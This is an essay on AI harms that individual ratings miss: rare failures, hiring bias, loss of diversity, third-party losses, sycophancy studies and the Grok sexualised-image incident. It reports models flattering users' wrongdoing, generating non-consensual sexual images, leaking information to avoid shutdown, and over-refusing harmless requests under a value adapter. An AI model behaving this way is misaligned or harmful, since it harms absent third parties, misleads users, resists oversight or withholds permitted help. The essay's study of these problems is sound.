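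Philosophers usually approach this question through a case in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which McMahan (2021) retells in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*. A thousand torturers each have a button and a victim. Pressing the button gives that victim a thousand simultaneous electric shocks for eight hours. One shock is imperceptible, but a thousand together are agony. The buttons are then rewired so that each torturer gives a single shock to each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer perceptibly affects anyone. Parfit called them the harmless torturers, and thought that each acts just as wrongly as he did before the rewiring.

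Parfit offered two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. Perhaps pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, in which case each torturer adds a little to the suffering of a thousand people, and the total is large. Or each may act wrongly because of what they all do together, even if no single one of them causes any pain. To separate these explanations, Parfit imagined a lone torturer who adds one imperceptible shock to pain that has natural causes. Many people think this man does nothing wrong, which counts against the first explanation. Parfit disagreed with them, and in a later printing he asked how it could matter whether someone adds to pain caused by other people or by nature.

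McMahan thinks neither explanation is adequate. He assumes each shock is barely perceptible, and imagines a thousand people who each shock a thousand victims but have no victims in common. A million people then feel a faint pain for eight hours. Each of the thousand causes the same total suffering as a harmless torturer, yet what she does seems far less bad. According to McMahan, the difference is that a harmless torturer knowingly adds to a very great harm that particular people are suffering.

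The distinction also applies to chatbots. An overlong answer that wastes two seconds for each of 100 million readers resembles McMahan's million faint pains. But if a lonely man talks to a chatbot every evening, and each reply makes him very slightly less inclined to ring a friend, all the effects fall on him. After a thousand replies he may have no friends left. A rater who sees only one of those replies has no more reason to object to it than to the overlong answer.

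### Does each act make a difference?

The harmless torturers case is also a problem for the definition of actual harm, which compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened. If removing any one shock would have left every victim feeling the same, then each shock does zero harm, and the harm from a thousand shocks adds up to zero even though the victims are in pain. So either some of the shocks do make a difference, or total harm can't be found by measuring each act separately and adding up the results.

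Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that some of these individual acts do make a difference. He begins with an easier case, in which a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in every 25 causes the farm to raise and slaughter 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, so the expected effect of her purchase is one chicken. In general, if $n$ acts together lead to a bad result of size $B$ and one of them triggers it, each act has an expected harm of $B/n$.

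This works only if the customer knows nothing about where the trigger is. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post, discusses an argument by the philosopher Mark Budolfson that details such as buffers in the supply chain might make her confident that she is far from the trigger. Her expected effect would then be much less than one chicken.

The torture case seems to have no trigger, because each extra shock raises the current by an imperceptible amount. Kagan replies that a series made up entirely of imperceptible steps is impossible. A victim asked at each setting whether she is in pain would say no at setting 0 and yes at setting 1,000. If every setting felt just like the one before, her answer could never change, so at least one step must feel different. The difference may be small, such as a first hint of hesitation in her "no". She may not even notice it when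 she compares the two settings directly, but only when she compares each with having no current.

In a reply published the same year, Julia Nefsky doubted that a difference in what the victim reports must reflect a difference in what she feels. She also pointed out that a harm may have no exact starting point, just as there may be no single fish whose removal leaves a population unable to replenish itself. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) accepts that Kagan's argument has serious shortcomings but defends its conclusion. He argues that the best theories of vagueness all imply a threshold somewhere in such a series.

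Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, uses a lottery to avoid relying on reports or vagueness. A random draw sets the machine somewhere from 0 to 999. Someone then offers to turn the dial one notch above whatever number comes up. If no notch ever makes the victim worse off, this one won't either, whatever the draw, so accepting the offer seems permissible. But while settings 1 to 999 are as likely as before, a 1 in 1,000 chance of no discomfort has become a 1 in 1,000 chance of the worst discomfort the machine can produce. That is clearly bad for her. So either some notch does make her worse off, or an act can be wrong even though it is guaranteed not to make anyone worse off. The harmless torturer loses his excuse in both cases, and the argument doesn't require identifying which notch does the harm.

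Nefsky doesn't want to excuse him either, but she argues that the usual explanations of what he does wrong fail. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, she asks why someone whose act changes nothing should count as a member of the group that does the harm. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) argues that an adequate explanation must show how a single act can influence the outcome. She had earlier proposed that an act can make progress towards an outcome without by itself making the difference. In *The problem of collective impact*, Asker (2023) objects that this proposal fails Nefsky's own tests for a solution.

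A developer can partly avoid this dispute. She decides how a model will answer everyone, so she can compare giving all of the slightly harmful replies with giving none of them, and that difference is large on anyone's view. But in reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters score replies one at a time. On a scale from 0 to 10, a rater who believes a reply does a thousandth of a point of harm will enter 0, the same score as a rater who believes it does none.

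Some harms that seem tiny are actually risks of large harms. A trace of poison in a city's water, for example, may kill one person in a million and leave nearly everyone else exactly as healthy as before. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argued that probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate the chance of an accident, handles allegedly imperceptible effects on large numbers of people better than Parfit's account does.

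### One conversation in 10,000

If a system does serious harm in a fraction $p$ of its conversations, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen conversations contain no such case is

$$P(\text{no case})=(1-p)^n$$

If a system does serious harm in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, its developer needs to rate about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one harmful case. If the system holds 100 million conversations a day, it does serious harm in about 10,000 of them.

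Finding no harm in a sample rules out little, as the same formula shows. The third column gives the highest rate of harm at which there would still be a 5% chance of finding none in the sample.

| Conversations rated | Chance of no case if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Highest rate a clean sample leaves open | Cases a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 30 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
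| 30,000 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |

These figures hold only if the rater recognises the harm when she sees it. If she notices only one wrong dose in ten, the required sample grows from 30,000 conversations to 300,000. She will also flag some harmless conversations. If she flags 1% of them, a sample of 30,000 gives her about 300 false alarms and, on average, three real cases. Somebody then has to investigate every flagged conversation to tell which are real.

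Average ratings can hide rare, severe harm. If one conversation in 10,000 leads to a case like the toddler's overdose, rated 7 points on the harm scale, the average harm per conversation rises by only 0.0007 points. Comparing two models' average ratings is unlikely to detect that difference. A system that does 0.0007 points of harm in every conversation would have the same average. Anyone who agrees with McMahan will think these two systems very different, but a developer who looks only at the average can't tell them apart.

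Rarity causes the same problem in training. A set of 100,000 rated conversations would contain about ten of the grave cases. Even if the raters label all ten correctly, a reward model can get every one wrong and still agree with 99.99% of the labels.

Developers therefore look for rare failures deliberately, for instance by asking testers to write requests that are likely to cause them. This finds kinds of harm that a random sample would miss, but it can't show how common they are, because testers don't write what ordinary users write. Estimating a rate requires a very large number of ordinary conversations. Sharma and colleagues could estimate a rate as low as 1 in 6,000 only because an AI model graded about 1.5 million conversations, so their estimate relied on the model's judgement.

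### Thirty per cent and 27 per cent

A company uses software to decide which job applicants to interview. The software selects 30% of one group and 27% of another, though the two groups are equally well qualified. A rater who goes through the decisions will find nothing odd about any of them, because most applicants in both groups are rejected and an application usually contains something that would justify turning it down.

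To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, using the customary test that gives a false positive 5% of the time, an auditor needs this many applicants from each group:

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.30\times0.70+0.27\times0.73)}{(0.30-0.27)^2}\approx 3{,}500$$

An employer with 500 applicants a year from each group would have to wait seven years to have enough applicants to detect the gap. If the auditor suspects that the problem affects only older women in one group, she needs about 3,500 of them. The gap would also pass the four-fifths rule, because the lower selection rate is 90% of the higher one. Under this rule of thumb, which American regulators have used since 1978, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate suggests discrimination.

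The software turns down 7,300 out of 10,000 applicants in the disadvantaged group. At the other group's rejection rate, it would have turned down 7,000, so about 300 people have lost an interview, but nobody can say which 300. If the software applies a higher bar to the whole group, a randomly chosen rejected applicant from that group has about a 4% chance of being one of them. The company would be wrong to say that the software harmed nobody, even though no rejected applicant can be sure that it harmed her.

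In practice, it is hard to tell whether two groups of applicants are equally well qualified. Groups differ in education, experience and the jobs they apply for, so a gap in acceptance rates might come from these differences, and applicants might be treated unfairly even when the rates are equal. An auditor needs a measure of merit that doesn't come from the system she is auditing.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

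Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had such a measure in 2019, when they published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. American hospitals were using risk scores from commercial software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care to people with complex needs. The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital, and compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score.

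At the hospital's cutoff score for automatic enrollment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The software did not use race as an input. It predicted the cost of a patient's care about equally well for both groups. But the health-care system spent about \$1,800 less per year on a Black patient than on an equally ill white patient, so an accurate cost forecast understated how much care Black patients needed. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of enrolled patients from 18% to 47%. When they worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the excess illness among Black patients fell by 84%.

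Cost played the same role here as ratings do in training a chatbot. It was easy to record and usually rose and fell with what the hospital cared about. The software caused harm because it learned to predict cost accurately. A doctor looking at one patient's score could not notice the harm, because the score was a reasonable forecast of that patient's bills.

### Language models as recruiters

Employers now use language models for similar decisions. Auditors can't easily find thousands of equally qualified applicants, so they invent them. The method comes from a 2004 experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more replies than those with distinctively Black names.

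Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the method to fourteen language models. They made four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names. The model saw one candidate at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer a telephone interview.

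GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, said yes to applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than to those with Black-sounding names. That gap is somewhat larger than the 1.6 points that a field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini from 2026, showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in the training that follows a model's initial training on text caused the reversal, but they didn't test this, and only one of their models is from before 2024.

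Pairing makes an audit far more sensitive because it compares two versions of the same application. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 5.8% of pairs. If the interview software above did so in 6% of pairs, about 520 pairs would be enough to detect its 3-point gap.

The pairs also show how often a change of name changed the outcome. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black-sounding names by 3.01 points, the largest difference for race in the study, but it gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. The gap implies that about 2,180 of these favoured the Black-sounding name and about 1,460 the white-sounding one. Some of this may be due to particular names rather than to race, but the name still changed the outcome. A model could do this just as often and have a gap of zero, because the gap measures the net effect on a group and not the number of people who missed an interview because of their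 name.

Other audits have had different results. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower ones. These differences could change the chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points. Comparing only women with men would not have revealed the penalty for Black men.

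*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download, varying the job advertisement instead of the candidate. Advertisements that stressed assertiveness and drive lowered female candidates' scores, and more cooperative wording partly reversed this. Wording that implicitly discouraged some groups lowered non-white candidates' scores much more. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete effect), the effect was 0.31 for women and between 0.65 and 0.76 for non-white candidates. The main cause was an explicit label giving the candidate's race or gender. Real applications seldom carry such a label, so effects of this size may not appear in practice.

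*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the choice of test can affect the result about as much as the demographic bias being measured. The disagreement between these audits fits that view. Both the direction and the size of the bias seem to depend on whether a model gives a score or a yes-or-no answer, and whether it sees a name or a label. To find out what its own software does, a company would have to test it with the instructions and advertisements the company uses.

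Even a good audit of this kind measures only who gets an interview. Rismani and colleagues found that 46% of the measures in their review concerned fairness, more than any other principle, and that nearly nine in ten of those fairness measures assessed a model or its output. The audits count a rejection the same way whether the applicant has five other interviews that week or has been out of work for a year, though it does little damage to the first applicant and a great deal to the second.

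### When everyone gets the same help

Some harm that no single output shows can be found without comparing groups. If many people use the same assistant, each person's work may improve while everyone's work becomes more alike.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some could ask a language model for ideas first. Readers judged the stories written with the model's help to be better and more creative, especially when the writer was not very creative. But those stories were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone. A reader who rates each story on its own will rightly reward the assistant for improving it, but her ratings won't reflect that similarity.

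For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2024) had people write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. Switching to a different assistant may not restore much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) put open-ended questions to more than 70 models and found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers.

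The two writing experiments were short and used models that are now old, so they can't show how strong the effect is today or whether it lasts. They also measured similarity, which is not always harmful. For example, everyone who asks for the right dose of paracetamol should get the same answer.

The harm is easier to see in hiring. Imagine ten employers who each interview 27% of applicants. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject the same person is $0.73^{10}$, or about 4%. If all ten use the same model with the same instructions and it always gives the same verdict, the chance is 73%. Each employer still interviews 27% of applicants, so an audit of any one of them would show no change. But most applicants now get no interviews, and the rest get ten. Real employers differ in what they ask for, so the true figure would lie between 4% and 73%. The concern is plausible,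 since Gao and colleagues report that virtually all of the 500 largest American companies use screening software from a single firm, Workday. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday must face claims that its software discriminates by race, sex and age.

### Do people care less about statistical victims?

Once someone has counted the harm, the people who decide about a system still have to act on the result. Many people believe they won't, because statistics don't move people. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic illustration in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968). He wrote that if a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation to keep her alive until Christmas, the post office will be swamped with small donations, but if the lack of a sales tax makes hospitals slightly worse and causes a barely perceptible rise in preventable deaths, few people will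 shed a tear.

His two cases differ in many ways besides the fact that one victim is known. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to isolate the effect of that fact. In a laboratory game, people gave more to players who had lost money when the losers had already been drawn at random than when they were about to be drawn, although they learned nothing about the losers in either case. In a field study, people gave more towards a home for a needy family when the charity had already chosen the family than when it had yet to choose one from the same list.

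In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) then tried to correct the imbalance by telling donors about it. The donors gave less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones. If AI developers responded the same way, warning them not to be swayed by vivid incidents might make them care less about those incidents but no more about the 10,000 cases a day.

The evidence has weakened considerably since then. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and willingness to help, which would account for 0.25% of the variation in how much people help. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the 2007 research and found no effect. According to their confidence interval, identification explains at most 0.3% of the variation in donations. They also reanalysed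 the studies in the meta-analysis, allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and the average correlation fell to 0.002.

Sampling arithmetic explains much of why developers overlook rare or scattered harm, since a developer can't neglect 10,000 cases she has never detected. It would be a mistake to rely on the identifiable-victim effect to explain it. The failed replication doesn't show that Schelling was wrong about public appeals, where newspapers and charities choose which victims people hear about, because a donation experiment is poor evidence about those appeals whatever its result.

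Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, had proposed a different reason for the contrast, which may be more relevant to AI. Of the four possible causes they examined, the main one appeared to be the share of people at risk who are harmed. A child trapped in a well is the only person in danger there, so a rescue saves everyone. Ten thousand harmful conversations are only 0.01% of the total if a system has 100 million a day. If people respond to that percentage, they may dismiss a harm they would take seriously if they saw the number of people affected, whether or not they know anyone's name. Developers can easily guard against this by reporting both figures.

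## What happens when the person harmed is absent?

Hindsight and larger samples help a developer find harm to the people whose experience the ratings record. They help much less when the harm falls on a *third party*, someone who is affected by an answer but neither asked for it nor rates it. A user who clicks thumbs-up usually means that the answer was good for her. If it was bad for her sister, her sister has no way to rate it.

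### The missing term

Suppose Ruth is selling a car whose gearbox slips when hot. She tells a chatbot about the fault and asks it to write an advertisement. Advert A omits the fault, and advert B mentions it. Ruth gets £600 more for the car with A than with B. The buyer pays that £600 and loses another £300 when the car breaks down and he misses a day's work. He is £900 worse off than with B, so together they lose £300.

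Let $u$ be an answer's benefit to the user and $v$ its benefit to everyone else, which is negative if they lose. The total benefit is $u+v$, but the user's rating is closer to

$$R=u+\lambda v$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight that other people's gains and losses have in her rating. The ratings of A and B differ by $600-900\lambda$, so A gets the higher rating whenever $\lambda$ is below two-thirds. If £300 is worth one point of a reward model's score, the usual formula for paired comparisons gives these probabilities:

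| Weight on the buyer ($\lambda$) | Chance that Ruth prefers A to B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 1/2 | 62% |
| 2/3 | 50% |
| 1 | 27% |

A reward model trained on ratings from many users like Ruth learns whatever weight they give to buyers. At $\lambda=0$ the second term is missing, so the ratings would be the same whether the buyer lost £900 or £9,000. His interests affect the reward only where they coincide with Ruth's. People's interests often coincide. A good recipe is good for the cook's guests too, and many requests hardly affect anyone but the user. A chatbot trained this way could therefore seem considerate in nearly every conversation, and a developer would notice the missing term only by looking at cases where someone other than the user stands to lose.

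Hindsight ratings would not account for the harm to the buyer. They worked in the simulated shop because the customer who rated the chatbot had also bought the wrong television. A month after the sale, Ruth is still £600 better off, and she has no reason to lower her rating unless the buyer complains.

A low $\lambda$ can mean that Ruth doesn't care about the buyer, or just that she hasn't thought about him. The chatbot can influence whether she thinks about him. If it says that the buyer will probably discover the fault on his first long drive, she may choose B after all. If it only praises her photographs of the car, she may never consider him.

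This doesn't mean a chatbot should give full weight to every loss. If it helps someone write a better job application, the runner-up may lose the job, which the counterfactual account counts as harm. Hardly anyone would want the chatbot to write a worse application for that reason. Ruth's advert is different because it conceals something the buyer could reasonably expect to know. The formula doesn't settle the moral question of how much weight a third party's loss deserves, but a weight of zero is hard to defend.

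### Advice about people who are not there

People often ask chatbots about a quarrel with someone who isn't in the conversation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how models answer such questions and how the answers affect users. It defines *social sycophancy* as a model's general affirmation of the user, including her actions, views and self-image. Social sycophancy is harder to detect than agreement with a false statement because there is often no fact to check it against.

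Cheng and colleagues began by giving 11 models three sets of texts. Four were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and anyone can download the other seven. They then used a language model to classify the answers and calculated how often the models affirmed the user's action, counting only answers that took an explicit side.

| Texts | Number | Affirmed by people | Affirmed by models, on average |
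|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48 points more |
| Posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong | 2,000 | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues summarise this by saying that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The figure appears to be in percentage points, because individual models were between 38 and 55 percentage points above the human rate of 39%, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. On average, then, the models affirmed the user in about 87% of the answers that took a side, whereas a relative increase of 49% would give only 58%.

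However, most answers gave no clear verdict. The median model gave one on only 885 of the requests for advice and 1,432 of the harmful statements, so explicit approval of a harmful action was closer to one answer in ten than one in two. This may understate the problem, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral answer as approval. Rates also varied widely between models, from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen on the Reddit posts, according to The Decoder.

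The approval was often indirect. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, and who asked whether this was wrong. The model replied that the user's actions, though unconventional, "seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. This answer might please the user but not the girlfriend.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written a Reddit post and that readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply's tone was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants were told that the reply came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real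 quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with either an affirming or a critical chatbot.

Participants then rated, on a 7-point scale, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much an affirming reply changed these ratings compared with a critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair |
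|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, source varied | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had received a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an affirming one.

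Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the affirming model's ability and integrity more, and were 13% more inclined to come back to it. A warmer tone did not significantly change their conviction or willingness to repair. Participants who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

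Training on these quality ratings would therefore favour the reply that leaves users less willing to make amends. In an exploratory analysis, the affirming replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which suggests one reason for their effect. In the terms of Ruth's example, they may have lowered $\lambda$ by making the user think less about the other person.

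But these experiments measured outcomes only for the participants. Nobody asked the friends and relatives on the other side of the quarrels whether they ended up better or worse off. An apology usually helps the other person, but it may be unwelcome or come from someone who has nothing to apologise for. Reddit readers had at least judged the writer to be wrong in the imagined quarrels, but nobody had heard the other side of the real ones, so the critical chatbot may have persuaded some people to apologise to a relative who had treated them badly.

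The experiments also had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from affirmation making people less willing to apologise and how much from criticism making them more willing. All participants lived in the United States, and customs about apology differ elsewhere.

### A letter about the human baseline

In July 2026, *Science*, which published the study, printed a reply by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepts that affirming answers cause the changes in users, and describes sycophancy as a predictable by-product of training on users' preferences. Meng objects mainly to the human baseline, because people flatter one another too, and highly rated forum comments may be a poor guide to how people talk to someone they know. Meng also warns that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be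 less pleasant to use, in a passage quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026).

Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the chatbot's role, and that users often expect one chatbot to play several roles. For their baseline, they chose people with no stake in the quarrel because users often see a chatbot as a neutral outsider. Judgements from paid online workers led to similar results. Cheng and colleagues say it is an open question whether a close friend would be more or less critical than these strangers.

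Meng's objection affects the comparison of models with people much more than it affects the experiments, which compare one AI reply with another. But it also matters for actual harm, which needs a baseline too. If a chatbot takes a man's side in a quarrel with his brother, the brother may be no worse off if the man would otherwise have rung a friend who did the same. But if the man would otherwise have slept on it and apologised in the morning, the chatbot may have prevented the apology. A baseline taken from a forum can't show which case is more common.

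### Sexualised images of real people

The absent person's loss is much clearer in the case of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In the winter of 2025–26, users had Grok turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised pictures without the consent of the people shown. The users got what they asked for, and the people in the pictures usually had no part in the exchange, so user satisfaction did not reflect the harm.

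The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) reports that on 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added a button to the social network X that made it easier to edit images there, including other people's. Within days, users were asking for sexualised pictures, some of children. The companies say they began investigating on 28 December. They blocked such requests to Grok's public account on X on 8 January, and extended the block to Grok's other services on 14 January.

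Nobody knows exactly how many images Grok made. News reports put the number at 1.8 million by 8 January. The non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated about 3 million over the same eleven days, including more than 23,000 images of children. The Commissioner takes no position on the number. X said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts reported by users in Canada. That figure covers one country and one part of the service, so it isn't directly comparable with the worldwide estimates. Like other incident records, it also leaves out whatever nobody reported, and the person depicted may never see the image.

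xAI had thought about misuse before the scandal. Its privacy assessment noted that people could use such a system for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but it treated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk in view of the existing safeguards. The Commissioner found that xAI had not considered what would happen if large numbers of users tried it. The label was a rating of harm by the company that offered the service, and the people who would bear the harm had no say in it.

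An image of an adult also doesn't show whether she agreed to it. A swimsuit picture that a model ordered of herself can look the same as one that someone made of a colleague without her consent, though only the colleague has been wronged. Sexualised images of children are harmful whatever anyone claims about consent. Neither company had a process for checking consent, and both told the Commissioner that users are primarily responsible for what they generate.

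A lack of information about consent can't explain every case, however. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Grok still produced sexualised images when users told it that the person had not consented.

The Commissioner concluded in findings published on 11 June 2026 that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law, because they lacked valid consent and the harm to the people depicted clearly outweighed the benefits of allowing such images. The companies disagreed. X said its measures had roughly halved the violations, but didn't give the total. Both companies promised further safeguards but refused to suspend the image generator. The Commissioner judged the complaint well founded and still unresolved.

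European regulators have been slower to reach a result. On 12 January, the British media regulator Ofcom opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), which was still under way in mid-October, with no finding on illegal content. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a separate investigation on 26 January. Ireland's data protection authority opened another, according to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*.

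Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent. According to The Journal, the ban covers both people who use a system for this purpose and companies that offer one without adequate safeguards. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

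A right to complain gives the person in the picture a way to object that user ratings don't give her, and a large fine gives the company a reason to consider the harm to her even if its users don't. Both depend on enforcement, which began badly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, summarising Politico's reporting, cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed a regulator, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

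### Can written values supply the missing term?

In reply to the argument about ratings, developers can say that they don't have to let the user set the weight on other people. They can write a document setting out the values a model should follow, include the interests of third parties, and train the model to follow it. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution. If a rater, human or AI, scores answers against such a document, $\lambda$ depends on the document and how the rater applies it, rather than on how much Ruth cares about the buyer.

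This is a good reply to the problem of users who don't care, but it works less well when nobody has the relevant information. A rater who reads about a quarrel has only the user's account of it, and if Ruth never mentions the gearbox, the model can't include it in the advert, whatever the written principles are. The model can still ask a question or point out that there is another side, but it can't know what the brother would say.

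In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested whether text illustrating Claude's constitution could change how other companies' models behave. They had Claude Opus 5 write roughly 18,000 pieces of advice and short stories, then used these to train a small add-on for models of up to 8 billion parameters. In one test, the model had simulated access to email and could leak embarrassing information about someone to achieve its goal or avoid being shut down. The add-on almost eliminated leaking. Putting a summary of the constitution in the model's instructions reduced leaking less, but still more than ordinary safety instructions did.

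Written values can protect a third party, at least when the model has learned them in training and the threat to that person is obvious. But the version of the add-on that Lowet and Kurzeja recommend raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and made the models somewhat worse at coding and using tools. Lowet and Kurzeja tested only small models, and they acknowledge that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

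*ManagerBench* (2025) comes closer to measuring $\lambda$. It gives a model a choice in which the harmful option brings an operational benefit, then varies the size of the benefit and the share of people harmed. Every model tested avoided harm more as that share rose, so none gave other people a weight of zero. With 5% of people harmed, some models were more willing to accept the harm when the benefit was 50% than when it was 10%. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the size of the benefit made little difference.

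These results are encouraging, but the models are now more than a year old and the choices made the harm obvious. People who want help with an advert or an angry message to a brother seldom say how much it will harm someone else.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) includes a test that can separate the two difficulties. It sets a model's assigned goal against 18 harms of varying severity, from threatening to reveal someone's minor embarrassing mistake to switching off a hospital's patient monitors for an hour. When the model acts as an agent, it gets both the facts and the harm in one version of the test, but only the facts in another, where it has to work out that someone will suffer. A model that refuses in the first version and goes ahead in the second gives other people some weight but fails to notice when they are at risk.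 Ruth's request resembles the second version because she mentions the gearbox but not the buyer.

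## Is harm from unfamiliar technology overrated or underrated?

Once someone reminds Ruth of the buyer, she can guess what will happen to him, because plenty of people have bought cars with hidden faults. With a new technology, raters have few past cases to guess from. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a synthetic copy of his own voice to record an audiobook. A rater will probably call the answer harmful if they think of telephone fraud, but not if they think of tape recorders.

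A simple model shows how much the comparison matters. Let $p$ be a rater's first guess at how often such answers lead to harm, and let $m$ be the number of real cases that would count as much with her as that guess. If she then hears of $n$ cases, $k$ of them harmful, a reasonable new estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{mp+k}{m+n}$$

Suppose the true rate is 1% and $m$ is 20. The rater who thinks of fraud starts at 30%, and the one who thinks of tape recorders starts at 0.1%. After ten harmless cases, their estimates are 20% and 0.07%. The first is 20 times the true rate, and the second is about one-fifteenth of it. After 10,000 cases, 100 of them harmful, both estimates are very close to 1%.

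In this model, unfamiliarity makes judgements of harm unreliable but doesn't bias them in either direction. Experience corrects them only if people notice the harm. If they notice one harmful case in ten, then $k$ is 10 instead of 100 after 10,000 cases, and both raters put the rate of harm below 0.2%. They badly underrate the harm despite having a lot of experience with the technology.

### Dread and the unknown

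People judge risk by more than the number of cases. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) sums up a decade of research, much of it with his fellow psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, on what makes people consider a technology risky. In their method, the *psychometric paradigm*, people rated the riskiness of hazards such as bicycles, pesticides and nuclear power. They also described each hazard, for example by saying whether exposure was voluntary and whether the harm was immediate. Many of these characteristics were correlated, and a statistical method called factor analysis reduced them to two main factors.

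*Dread risk* is high for hazards that frighten people, seem beyond their control, could kill many at once and put some people in danger for the benefit of others. *Unknown risk* is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both, while microwave ovens scored high on unknown risk but low on dread risk.

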